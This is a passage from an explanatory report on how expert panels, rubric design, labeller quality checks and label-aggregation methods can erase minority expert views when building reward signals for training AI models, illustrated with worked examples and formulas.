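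*The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* warns that even in an anonymous panel, seeing which way most members lean can push people to drop legitimate dissent. *(Con)Figuring out influence*, which used Delphi to study decisions in emergency departments, cautions that its participants may have changed their answers because they mistakenly believed the majority must be right. Experts may resist this pressure better than students do, as *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* cites earlier research in which people with more expertise changed their opinions less between rounds.

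As with the sleep technologists' votes, a developer who keeps the first-round answers as well as the last can check for false convergence.

### SHELF and IDEA

SHELF, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, brings the experts together in a workshop. Suppose they have to estimate what share of patients with a certain symptom have a serious disease. They first read the same summary of the evidence. Each expert then privately writes down a median and quartiles, which a facilitator turns into a probability curve. The experts then see all the curves and explain why theirs differ.

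Finally, the group agrees on a single curve. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion, so an expert can accept the curve without changing their mind. If both sides argued well, the curve should be wide, but a wide curve looks the same whether the experts disagreed or were all equally unsure.

The ecologist Mark Burgman and colleagues developed IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which combines the discussion of a workshop with the private answers of Delphi. Each expert researches the question and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The facilitator shows everyone's estimates without names. The experts then discuss the evidence and check that they understand the question in the same way, which is meant to remove misunderstandings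 and doesn't require them to agree. They each give a second estimate in private, and the facilitator averages these.

### Two ways to average probabilities

IDEA needs a formula to combine the final estimates, and so does any other procedure that lets experts keep their own opinions. The two usual formulas are the linear pool and the logarithmic pool. If expert i gives an event the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, then:

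linear pool = Σ wᵢpᵢ

logarithmic pool = Πpᵢ^wᵢ / [Πpᵢ^wᵢ + Π(1 − pᵢ)^wᵢ]

Suppose one physician puts the chance of a disease at 0.9, another puts it at 0.5, and they have equal weights. The linear pool is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.70. For the logarithmic pool, the product for the disease is √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.67, and the product against it is √(0.1 × 0.5), or 0.22. Dividing 0.67 by the sum of the two products gives 0.75. The logarithmic pool is higher because it takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so their geometric mean is 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

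The logarithmic pool handles new evidence more consistently than the linear pool. If a test result multiplies every physician's odds by 4, the logarithmic pool gives 0.92 whether the physicians update before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 0.89 if they update first and 0.90 if they pool first. But in the logarithmic pool, a single expert who assigns a probability of zero makes the result zero.

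The difference between linear and logarithmic pooling matters more for preserving disagreement when experts estimate a quantity. Suppose one expert thinks a drug starts to work at about 10 mg and another thinks it does so at about 40 mg, and each expert's uncertainty is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mg. The linear pool has two peaks, at 10 and 40 mg. The logarithmic pool is a single bell curve centred on 25 mg, with the same standard deviation. It therefore peaks at a dose that both experts considered very unlikely, much like the cloned policy that prescribed 25 mg.

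When each expert gives a single probability, even the linear pool hides the disagreement. A pooled result of 0.70 could come from these two physicians or from two who both said 0.70.

### Cooke's weights

Equal weights give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Asking experts to rate their own competence does little to fix this, since Dalkey found that students who rated themselves highly were no more accurate than their whole group. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they do on a test.

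The analyst prepares test questions, usually ten or more, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each test question and each real one, an expert states three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values create four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. The calibration score measures how far the results depart from this:

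C = P[χ²₃ > 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)]

Here N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell into range i, pᵢ is the share expected for a perfectly calibrated expert, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared random variable with three degrees of freedom. The sum is the KL divergence between the two sets of shares. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

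With 20 test questions, an expert whose four ranges contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers has a C of 1. An overconfident expert with 3, 7, 7 and 3 has a C of about 0.10. With 5 answers in each range, C drops to about 0.0001.

An expert could be well calibrated just by giving very wide ranges. Cooke therefore multiplies calibration by informativeness, which measures how much more concentrated the expert's answers are than a flat spread over all plausible values. If the expert with a C of 1 has an informativeness of 1.5, and the one with a C of 0.10 has an informativeness of 3, the products are 1.5 and about 0.3, which give weights of 83% and 17%. Calibration affects the weights more because it can vary by a factor of thousands, while informativeness usually varies much less. The analyst can also exclude experts below a minimum calibration, chosen to give the combined forecast the best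 score. The linear pool then combines the remaining experts' answers.

Scoring the combined forecast on the same questions used to set the weights would unfairly favour the weighting method. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, therefore set the weights on 80% of the test questions from each of 33 studies and scored the forecasts on the rest. These weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies, as measured by calibration multiplied by informativeness. The gain came from informativeness, which about doubled, while calibration on the remaining questions was worse than with equal weights.

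Critics can therefore argue that the result depends on the score, the same product Cooke uses to set the weights. Someone who cares mostly about avoiding overconfidence might prefer equal weights. Robert Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, left out one question at a time and found no reliable advantage for tested weights. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against tested weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast scored on that question. The objection is fair, but holding out 20% of a short test instead leaves only two or three questions to score. All these checks use test questions, so they cannot show that an expert who does well on them will do well on the real ones.

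The four procedures treat dissent quite differently:

| Procedure | Do the experts see one another's reasons? | Is agreement the aim? | Where dissent remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | In some versions, in writing | Usually | The spread of answers in the last round |
| SHELF | Yes, in discussion | Yes, on what an impartial observer would believe | The private curves from before the discussion |
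| IDEA | Yes, in discussion | No | The second private estimates |
| Cooke's model | Not as part of the method | No | The individual answers, even those with no weight |

In every case, the dissent is in the records, so a developer who receives only the final number or curve misses most of it.

### Judgments without an answer key

Even if the hypothetical panel of ten physicians uses one of these procedures and agrees that the patient has a 10% chance of serious disease, they may still disagree about referral. A physician who considers a missed disease L times as bad as a needless referral should refer when the chance of disease is above 1 / (1 + L). That threshold is about 5% for a physician whose L is 20, who would refer this patient, and about 17% for one whose L is 5, who would not.

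Cooke's model can help with the 10%, because patients' later diagnoses provide an answer key, whereas L has no such key. A test might show which physicians estimate risks best, but those physicians would have no better claim than the others to decide how many needless referrals an early diagnosis is worth. If a developer used the test results to weight the physicians' whole recommendations, skill at estimation would settle a dispute about values.

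Dalkey considered whether Delphi could work for values. He suggested that a group might be approaching a "correct" value judgment if its answers had a reasonable distribution and converged after feedback, and a similar group arrived at similar answers. A group with a shared prejudice would pass all three tests. A profession with two stable schools of thought would fail the first, because he counted a U-shaped distribution, with most answers at the two ends, as unreasonable. He also noted some evidence that people's personal values hardly converge after feedback.

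When values are at stake, the result depends on who is on the panel. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes clinical trials should measure, warns that feedback from a single mixed panel hides differences between groups such as patients and health professionals, and that the final list then depends on how many of each took part. It adds that organisers could weight the groups but have no guidance on what the weights should be. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that such weights should be decided democratically, for example by a deliberative council with expert advisers. This would make the choice of weights more legitimate, but it would not make the winning value correct in the way a diagnosis can be.

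### Keeping only the criteria that experts agree on

A committee writing a rubric has to deal with facts and values together, since a criterion such as "urges same-day referral" depends on both. The simplest solution is to keep only the criteria its members agree on.

Zheng and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria across 5,000 conversations. Some criteria were written for a single conversation, while 34 consensus criteria apply to many. According to *RubricsTree* (2026), the consensus criteria cover behaviour on which the physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies and avoiding unsafe advice. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a subset called HealthBench Consensus, made up of the 3,671 conversations with at least one consensus criterion that rewards good behaviour.

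The criteria in this subset are less clear than *RubricsTree* claimed when it chose them for reinforcement learning as an unambiguous and reliable training target. HealthBench's physicians often disagreed when grading answers against them. For the criteria on emergency referrals, Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 25.8% of cases. Physicians can easily agree that an answer should recommend emergency care when the patient needs it and still disagree about whether a particular patient does.

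Selecting criteria by agreement also removes the disputed ones. Suppose all ten physicians on a panel want an answer to ask for missing history, six want it to urge referral and four want it to explain testing first. Only the criterion about history survives. An answer that asks about history but recommends nothing would then receive full marks, and the rubric would look uncontroversial because it omits the decision the patient came for.

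A majority vote keeps more criteria but may make the disagreement harder to see. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote to keep or delete each proposed criterion, and a criterion needs at least two votes to stay. Suppose three physicians chosen at random from the panel each voted to keep the criterion for their own first choice and delete the other. Exactly one of the two would survive, and sometimes it would be the one favored by a minority of the full panel. The finished rubric would not show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one. The experts also suggest changes to the wording, which could preserve some of the disagreement, for example by limiting a criterion to patients with certain symptoms.

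Even without a vote, rubrics may seldom cover disputed questions. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the 1,135 criteria of a related test, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. An AI model classified the criteria, and the researchers checked samples by hand. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline, 28 contradicted one, and only 9 concerned a point on which the guideline reported a lack of consensus or evidence. Physicians may avoid writing criteria about such points, or guideline writers may rarely acknowledge them.

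*PanCanBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about pancreatic cancer, assigned each group of questions to two oncology fellows, who designed rubrics independently to reduce individual bias. An AI model then polished the rubrics, and the researchers checked that larger models scored at least as well as smaller ones from the same family. This check can expose a badly broken rubric, but it cannot show whether the rubric represents both fellows, because a larger model may do better under either one's priorities.

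### Evaluation standards built by Delphi

Delphi panels have recently produced several standards for judging AI systems or research that uses them. Between January and April 2025, 77 spine surgeons from several continents took part in a three-round Delphi on endoscopic disc surgery, and 58 completed it. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* then used the result to evaluate language models. A statement had strong agreement if at least 75% of the surgeons endorsed it. Statements endorsed by 50% to 75% went into another round and needed 66% for moderate agreement. The rest had no consensus.

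The study stresses that this standard represents one panel's opinion, not clinical truth. Its three categories are more useful than a list of agreed statements because they let an evaluator check whether a model presents an open question as settled. But a statement can count as moderate agreement even if a third of the surgeons reject it. The 19 surgeons who left early could also have affected the result, if those who disagreed with the majority were more likely to leave.

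In the Delphi study reported in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), senior software engineers ranked pieces of code by how easy they were to understand. Over three rounds, they saw anonymous summaries of the group's answers, considered the disagreements and revised their rankings. The study then tests other measures of comprehensibility against the final ranking, which it treats as an approximation of the truth. If engineers with different backgrounds find different code easy to read, that ranking is an average that may not fit any actual reader. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* describes another Delphi, which will decide what researchers should report when they use language models in qualitative studies.

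These panels produced or planned categories, a ranking and a reporting checklist, but no weighted rubric for training a model. A Delphi could produce one if panellists rated the importance of each criterion, but the median weight would again hide any disagreement. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes a better form of output, which sorts results into strong, conditional, operational and divergent consensus instead of applying a single percentage threshold. A rubric with these labels could mark the choice between referral and testing as divergent, or as conditional if the physicians agreed on which patients should be referred and which tested.

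### Panels of simulated experts

Real panels are slow and expensive, so some developers ask a language model to play every member. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, had a model write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model wrote three to seven criteria and weighted them from 1 to 3. The method combines the criteria into one list, removes exact duplicates and scores answers with the usual weighted sum.

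The roles did improve the rubrics. On RewardBench-2, a test of choosing the best answer, a small model was 51.2% accurate with the combined rubric and 33.0% to 37.8% accurate with criteria from a single role. Generating an ordinary rubric five times and pooling the results gave 43.9%, so the gain did not come only from having more criteria. The combined rubric was also the best reward for reinforcement learning. The model trained with it scored 32.1% on a difficult part of HealthBench, compared with 28.7% for the best single-voice rubric.

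This is good evidence that several roles can notice things that one prompt misses, but each test had a preferred answer or a fixed rubric, so it doesn't show that the roles disagree as real experts do. The method also has no step for resolving conflicts. Fu and colleagues deliberately leave similar and conflicting criteria in the list because they worry that a model asked to merge them would add its own bias. If one role calls for referral and another calls for testing first, both criteria go into the same sum. A concern that three roles word differently counts three times. They defend this by arguing that agreement between roles can be a sign of importance, but that argument is stronger for independent people than for one model playing several roles.

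If n judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Five roles with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. Using different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* compared 11 models with an expert consensus on obesity drugs but did not treat them as 11 independent votes, because several shared training data or design.

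Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, directly compared models from 2024 with a panel of specialists. In an earlier Delphi, 24 specialists had rated 180 statements about the future of AI in pathology and reached consensus on 141. The researchers ran each model five times per statement and treated the five answers as a panel. At a temperature of 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, Llama 3 reached "consensus" on all 180, including the 39 on which the specialists had not. Its ratings differed significantly from the specialists' on 46% of the statements. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that such agreement reflects the model's consistency and does not show that its answers are right.

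A simulated panel can also make real experts look mistaken. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined rubrics that human experts had written for professional and programming tasks. They used the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. If n of N panellists call a criterion essential, the ratio is:

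CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio runs from −1 to 1. In the hypothetical panel, a criterion that six of the ten physicians call essential has a ratio of 0.2, and one that four call essential has a ratio of −0.2, so the minority's criterion counts as inessential.

Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 rubrics gave more weight to criteria that "an expert panel judged less essential", but the panel was five personas that GPT-5.5 generated for each task. The finding is that some experts' weights conflicted with a model's output about which criteria matter. Those experts may have weighted their criteria badly, or they may have used knowledge of their profession that the model's output did not reflect.

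The best evidence for simulated panels concerns factual estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had model personas estimate risks, exchange reasons and revise their answers. The estimates correlated with known answers at 0.91 to 0.98 and agreed with real panels on most quantities in three earlier expert studies. This suggests that simulated panels could replace some of the work of estimating risks. But a simulated panel can get close to the experts' median without reproducing the minority's view, and none of these results concerns a dispute about values. A developer could reasonably use simulated roles to draft criteria and then ask real experts which ones they accept and how they would weight them.

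### What a committee can do with a disputed criterion

A committee can turn real experts' criteria and weights into a rubric in several ways. The table applies four of them to answers X and Y. X urges referral, Y explains testing first, and both ask for missing history. Which answer ranked higher depended on whether the rubric gave 8 points to referral or to testing.

| Design | Score of X | Score of Y | What the result shows about the dispute |
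|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only agreed criteria | 1.00 | 1.00 | Nothing |
| Average all ten physicians' weights | 0.67 | 0.60 | Nothing |
| Score by the majority's criteria and publish the minority's | 1.00 | 0.33 | Some experts would also give credit for testing |
| Score with both rubrics | 0.80 or 0.47 | 0.47 or 0.80 | The better answer depends on the rubric |

Keeping only agreed criteria is the safest choice for matters such as dangerous errors, where a committee wants no false alarms. In reinforcement learning, it also has the advantage of not pushing the policy towards X or Y, since both receive the same reward. The policy keeps whatever balance it learned earlier, though that balance may be unrelated to the panel's.

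Averaging the weights is convenient because it produces one score, but it gives X a small lead that GRPO then magnifies. Publishing the minority's criteria, as appeal courts publish dissenting opinions, lets later readers see what the majority rejected. This doesn't affect training unless someone includes those criteria in the reward.

Scoring with several rubrics preserves the most disagreement, as long as the committee reports which score came from which rubric. If it reported only the range, X and Y would both have 0.47 to 0.80 and look identical. It should also report that six physicians support one rubric and four support the other, since listing two rubrics without those counts could suggest an even split.

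This works well for testing a finished model, where nobody needs a single number. Training does need one, and choosing a rubric at random each time does not avoid the problem. If the developer picked the majority's rubric 60% of the time and the minority's 40%, the average rewards would be 0.67 for X and 0.60 for Y, the same as with averaged weights. In GRPO, with half the answers like X and half like Y, choosing one rubric for each group of answers would push the policy towards referral only a fifth as hard as the averaged weights do. The direction would be the same, however, and with enough training the four physicians' answer could disappear.

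## Quality checks that score experts by agreement

A committee can preserve a minority view only if the people who hold it are still members. Firms that supply expert data score their contractors and remove some of the low scorers. If the score measures agreement with others, firms can end up removing the four physicians who would test first along with the people who aren't paying attention.

Some labellers are careless or hostile. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who had worked on several companies' models and sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Another had used AI to do the work. A developer who doesn't check its labellers will train on labels like these, so it has to choose which check to use.

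### The usual checks

A gold question looks like an ordinary task, but the developer has already decided the answer. Each expert's score is the share of gold questions they get right. Peer agreement compares an expert's labels with those of colleagues who judged the same cases. Many projects also have a senior expert accept, correct or reject finished work. In adjudication, two experts label a case separately, and a third expert or a group discussion settles any disagreement.

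Gold questions are a fair test of attention when the answer is well established, but on a contested question they test whether the expert belongs to the same school of thought as the person who wrote the answer key. The choice of cases also affects who passes. With a pass mark of 85%, the average pathologist in the biopsy study would have failed on the full set of slides but passed easily on the invasive cancers.

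Review and adjudication can erase a disagreement even if no expert leaves the project. For the legal and financial tasks in PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited the work of each task's author and sent the author feedback. This is sensible for catching mistakes, but if the editor lowers a weight from 8 to 3, a dataset with only the final version won't show that anyone preferred 8. The experts who later checked PRBench's criteria also wrote brief justifications, and a developer who keeps those can see why someone objected.

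### How expert-data firms score and remove people

According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. An expert who loses a place on such a project loses a good deal of money.

Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data for AI companies, tells its contractors that each project has a minimum quality threshold. The project team chooses the formula, which typically counts reviewed tasks, negative ratings and approved disputes. A rating that an expert successfully disputes generally doesn't count against them. This gives dissenters some protection, but only if whoever decides the dispute accepts that the question has more than one defensible answer. Not every task receives feedback, so an expert may not know what to dispute. Evaluation results also affect pay rates, and the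 project team's decision to remove someone is final.

Mercor's *project offboarding* lists late work as a warning sign, along with substandard or repeatedly revised work from someone who communicates poorly. A project lead may then set a trial period with specific expectations before ending the contract. Contractors who falsify work or misuse AI may also lose pay. Under Turing's *Project Offboarding*, people removed from a project can't return to it. iMerit's *Project Release and Termination* lists performance concerns as one reason for removal, but removal doesn't necessarily exclude the person from other projects. iMerit also promises feedback as regularly as possible.

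Workers can describe only the parts of the system they see. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, follows a writer who joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria, which other workers then reviewed. She had to install monitoring software and never learned who the client was. Longreads quotes Dzieza on each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

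According to the internal documents that Cox obtained, reviewers should look for an overall pattern of AI use and should not explain their suspicions, because explanations would make it easier for contractors to hide AI use. This secrecy also makes a false accusation harder to answer. Software may make some of the decisions. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports a complaint alleging that Scale AI promised workers $25 to $40 an hour and then reduced their pay by algorithm.

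These accounts show that ratings can affect pay and future work, so an expert who knows this has a reason to write what the reviewer probably wants. It isn't clear from them how often reviewers mark down a defensible minority answer.

### A threshold that removes a school of thought

Suppose five experts each choose between immediate referral (R) and testing first (T) for the same 100 cases. They all agree on 80 cases. On the other 20, experts A, B and C choose R, while D and E choose T. Anyone who matches the majority on fewer than 85% of the cases must leave the project.

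A, B and C match the majority every time. D and E match it on 80% of the cases, so the check removes both. This raises the average agreement between two randomly chosen experts from 88% to 100%. The 20 disputed cases now have three identical labels each, like the other 80, and nothing in the remaining data shows that a second view existed.

Small changes in the rule would change which experts are removed. If the developer averaged each expert's agreement with the four others, D and E would score 85%, just enough to stay. If a senior expert from D and E's school had written gold answers for all 100 cases, A, B and C would score 80% and be removed instead. D could also pass the original test by giving the majority's answer on five of the disputed cases, but the developer would then record five opinions that D doesn't hold.

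A lower threshold would avoid much of this. Someone who picks R or T at random will match the majority about half the time, and someone who deliberately picks the worse answer will match it less often. A threshold of 65% would therefore catch nearly all such people without excluding D and E, but it would miss an expert who is careless only now and then.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more refined method in 1979. It estimates each expert's error rates without an answer key, and it is still a standard way of merging labels. It begins with a rough guess at the true label of each case, usually the share of votes for each answer, and then repeats two steps:

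1. Treat the current guesses as the truth, and estimate how often each expert gives each answer when R is true and when T is true.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each true label.

If p(t) is the overall share of cases whose true label is t, and eₖ(l|t) is the chance that expert k answers l when t is true, the second step is:

P(t | all labels) ∝ p(t) Πₖ eₖ(lₖ|t)

An expert who answers at random gives each label at the same rate whatever the truth is, so their labels don't affect the algorithm's estimate of the true label. But an expert who usually confuses R with T is still useful, because the algorithm learns to treat their R as evidence for T.

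Suppose half of the 80 undisputed cases are R and half are T. The 20 disputed cases start with a 60% chance of being R, because three of the five experts chose it. The expected number of R cases is therefore 40 + 12, or 52, and the expected number of T cases is 48. D and E appear to answer T in 12 of the 52 R cases, or 23%. A, B and C appear to answer R in 8 of the 48 T cases, or 17%. For each disputed case, the second step gives:

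R: 0.52 × 1³ × 0.231² = 0.028

T: 0.48 × 0.167³ × 1² = 0.0022

The chance of R rises from 60% to 93%, and after another round it is above 99.9%. In the algorithm's final estimates, the majority is almost certainly right, and D and E miss a third of all the patients who need referral.

This happens because the method assumes that every case has one true label and that experts make errors independently given that label. Both assumptions fail when there are two schools of thought. A disputed case may have two defensible answers, and D and E give the same answer because they share a principle. If each had independently made errors on a third of the 60 supposed R cases, both would have chosen T on about 7, and they would have disagreed with each other on about 27. Instead, both chose T on 20 and they never disagreed. That pattern is good evidence of a second school or a shared mistake, but the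 basic algorithm cannot represent either.

### Learned trust weights

Hosseini, Abdolali and their co-workers apply a similar idea to pairwise labels. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST, DON'T TRUST, OR FLIP*, add a trust weight αₖ for each expert to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(expert k prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ[r(a) − r(b)]))

Training fits the reward model and each expert's weight together. An expert who usually agrees with the model's current scores gains a positive weight. The weight of an expert who answers at random moves towards zero, so their labels have little effect. An expert who consistently disagrees gets a negative weight, and training then counts each of their votes for one option as a vote for the other.

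Inversion helps a great deal against sabotage. In a simulated robot task where one of four experts always preferred the worse movement, the policy trained with inversion succeeded about 85% of the time. The best rival method succeeded about half as often, and ordinary training almost never did. The advantage was smaller when the fourth expert answered at random. Inversion also outperformed a version of Dawid-Skene on a simulated walking task with two reliable experts, two random ones and one hostile one.

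Reversing the sign of every score and every trust weight leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no one can tell from the labels alone which side is hostile. The method starts by trusting every expert equally, so its result follows the larger group. It found the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one hostile one, but never with one reliable expert and three hostile ones.

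If a developer asked the hypothetical panel of ten physicians only to compare R with T, the four who prefer T would get negative weights, and the model would count their votes as votes for R. A six-to-four split would have the same effect on the scores as a unanimous vote. In the example with 100 cases, D and E would probably keep positive weights because they agree with the others on 80. The risk of reversing minority votes is therefore greatest when a developer saves money by asking experts only about disputed cases.

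The experts in these tests were simulations with one known goal. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting a dissenter's labels could override valid preferences where people differ. They also describe an earlier method, Crowd-PrefRL, that can identify minority viewpoints, although in its tests every user labeled every comparison.

### Dropping disputed answers and unstable criteria

A developer can discard the items on which graders disagree instead of giving some graders less weight. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) had two AI models grade each training answer against a rubric. If the two ratings were too far apart, the method replaced the answer's reward with the average for its group, so in GRPO the answer had no influence on the policy.

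Simply averaging the two judges produced a model that scored 0.307 on HealthBench, below the 0.338 achieved with the better judge alone. Dropping the roughly 5% of answers with the largest disagreements raised the score to 0.347. The best version, which also gave more weight to confident judges, reached 0.364. On a test of graduate-level science, the gain over the best single judge was much smaller, from 0.406 to 0.412.

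This is good evidence that some disagreement between AI judges is harmful noise, but applying the filter to human experts could remove the cases where their judgments are most informative. The two physicians whose rubrics ranked answers X (referral) and Y (testing first) in opposite orders differed by 0.33 on each answer. That exceeds the 0.30 limit Liu and colleagues used for one pair of judges, so the filter would remove both answers. This would favour neither school, which is fairer than inverting the minority's votes, but the model would learn nothing from the choice between X and Y. The filter would keep answers that cover both views, so training could still favour them.

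*RAR²* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and several universities, filters criteria instead of answers. One AI judge checks every criterion several times for each answer. If the judge says yes to half the answers every time and no to the rest, the criterion separates them reliably. If the judge wavers on every answer, the criterion may seem to separate them just as well after a single check. Repeated checks reveal the difference:

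ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

Here K is the number of checks, φ is the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same answer, and ρ is the share of variation in the average verdicts that reflects stable differences between answers. If φ is 0.2, one check gives a ρ of 0.20 and five give 0.56. The method keeps a criterion if ρ is likely enough to be at least 0.5.

Unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. Compared with ordinary rubric rewards, filtering them out raised average scores across five test sets by 3.1 percentage points for a small model and 3.7 for a larger one.

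This filter measures how inconsistently one judge applies a criterion, so it would keep a criterion that half of all physicians reject if the judge applied it consistently. It could still remove contested criteria if an AI judge is inconsistent on the questions that divide experts. Developers can exempt important criteria, and the filter keeps any criterion for which it has too little evidence.

### Catching carelessness without punishing dissent

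A sixth expert, F, joins the five who judged the 100 cases without accidental errors. F shares the majority's opinions but gives the wrong answer on a random fifth of the cases, including 16 of the 80 on which the others agree.

| Score | A, B and C | D and E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the first five experts' majority | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Match on the 80 undisputed cases | 100% | 100% | 80% |
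| Same answer when shown a case again | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Average agreement with the five others | 88% | 82% | 75% |
| The same, with more weight on clear cases | 93% | 89% | 83% |

Only the second score distinguishes the two dissenters from the careless expert, because D and E depart from the majority only on disputed cases. A developer can build a similar test from questions with checkable answers, such as a filing deadline, a maximum dose or a diagnosis that later tests confirmed. Cooke's performance weights depend on the same principle. Such questions test whether an expert knows the facts and is paying attention, but a lawyer who gets every deadline question right may still have poor judgment about strategy. Experts may also learn to recognise test questions and take more care with them.

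Repeating cases requires no answer key. F gives the same answer twice only when right both times or wrong both times, which happens 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. With only 20 repeated cases and an 85% threshold, F would still pass about one time in 13. Fixed thresholds are also risky on hard cases such as atypia, where pathologists often disagreed with their own earlier reading. Consistency also doesn't prove competence, since a careful saboteur and someone who always picks the first answer are both perfectly consistent. *RAR²* reports a similar problem with AI judges. Making a judge always choose its most likely verdict made it more consistent but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

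CrowdTruth, which Lora Aroyo, Chris Welty and colleagues developed, assumes that disagreement may come from the annotator, the case or the available labels, so it scores all three together. Disagreeing about an unclear case lowers an annotator's score less than disagreeing about a clear one, and disagreement that comes only from unreliable annotators lowers a case's clarity score less. The last row of the table shows a simplified version that weights each case by the share of expert pairs who agree on it. With an 85% threshold, ordinary average agreement would remove D, E and F, while the weighted score would remove only F.

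In 2018, Aroyo, Welty and colleagues reported that crowd workers' labels of medical sentences, processed this way, were as good as experts' labels. The method reduces the penalty for dissent but doesn't eliminate it. A threshold of 90% would still remove D and E, and a school that differed from the majority on more cases would score lower. The method also needs several people to judge each case, which is expensive with professionals.

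Written reasons are another source of evidence. A reviewer who doesn't know how the others voted can judge whether a reason is accurate and supports the answer, rather than whether the answer is right. D and E could explain why they test first, and F would struggle to defend an answer based on a misreading. But reviewers don't always separate these questions. In *VariErr NLI*, peers rejected many explanations that their writers still supported a month later. It is also easy to produce a fluent reason with AI, and Cox found this kind of cheating among contractors.

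### Paying for honest answers

Mercor pays by the hour or by the task. Peer-prediction schemes instead base each person's payment on how their answers relate to everyone else's, and are designed to make honesty the best strategy. Paying people only for matching their colleagues wouldn't do this, because a physician who expected to be in the minority would earn more by lying.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer k receives:

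score = ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the actual share of people who chose answer j, pⱼ is the share this person predicted, and yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the six physicians who prefer R predict that 80% of the panel will choose it, and the four who prefer T predict that 60% will. The geometric mean of the predictions is 0.71 for R and 0.26 for T. The actual shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the first part of the score is −0.17 for choosing R and 0.42 for choosing T. In the second part, the four who chose T lose nothing because they predicted the split exactly, while the six who chose R lose 0.10 each. A threshold on agreement would have penalised the four physicians who score highest here.

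A minority won't always score this well. If the panel had expected T to be more common than it was, choosing T would have scored below zero. The proof that honesty scores best also assumes a large group, honest answers from everyone else, and a shared starting belief about how opinions are distributed. Physicians from two schools may not share that belief, and a panel of three to ten is small. Panel members could also agree in advance on how to answer.

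The method has had some success with professionals. In a study published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some participants that truthful answers, as measured by the serum, would increase a donation to charity. Those participants admitted to more misconduct, especially the more serious kinds. But the survey asked people about their own behaviour, which is a different task from grading an AI answer.

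The serum also rewards sincere beliefs whether or not they are true. If the four physicians preferred T because they had all learned the same outdated figure for a test's accuracy, they would score as well as they would for a well-founded dissent. A developer would need a question with a checkable answer to discover the mistake.

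## Training a model to set out several defensible positions

A model trained on the panel's judgments will usually give each user a single recommendation, even if all four physicians who prefer to test first have passed every quality check. A developer could instead train the model to tell users that physicians disagree and explain what they disagree about.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, often combined in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model answers faithfully from whichever viewpoint someone specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

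| Goal | What the model does for the panel's patient | What a user who asks once learns |
|---|---|---|
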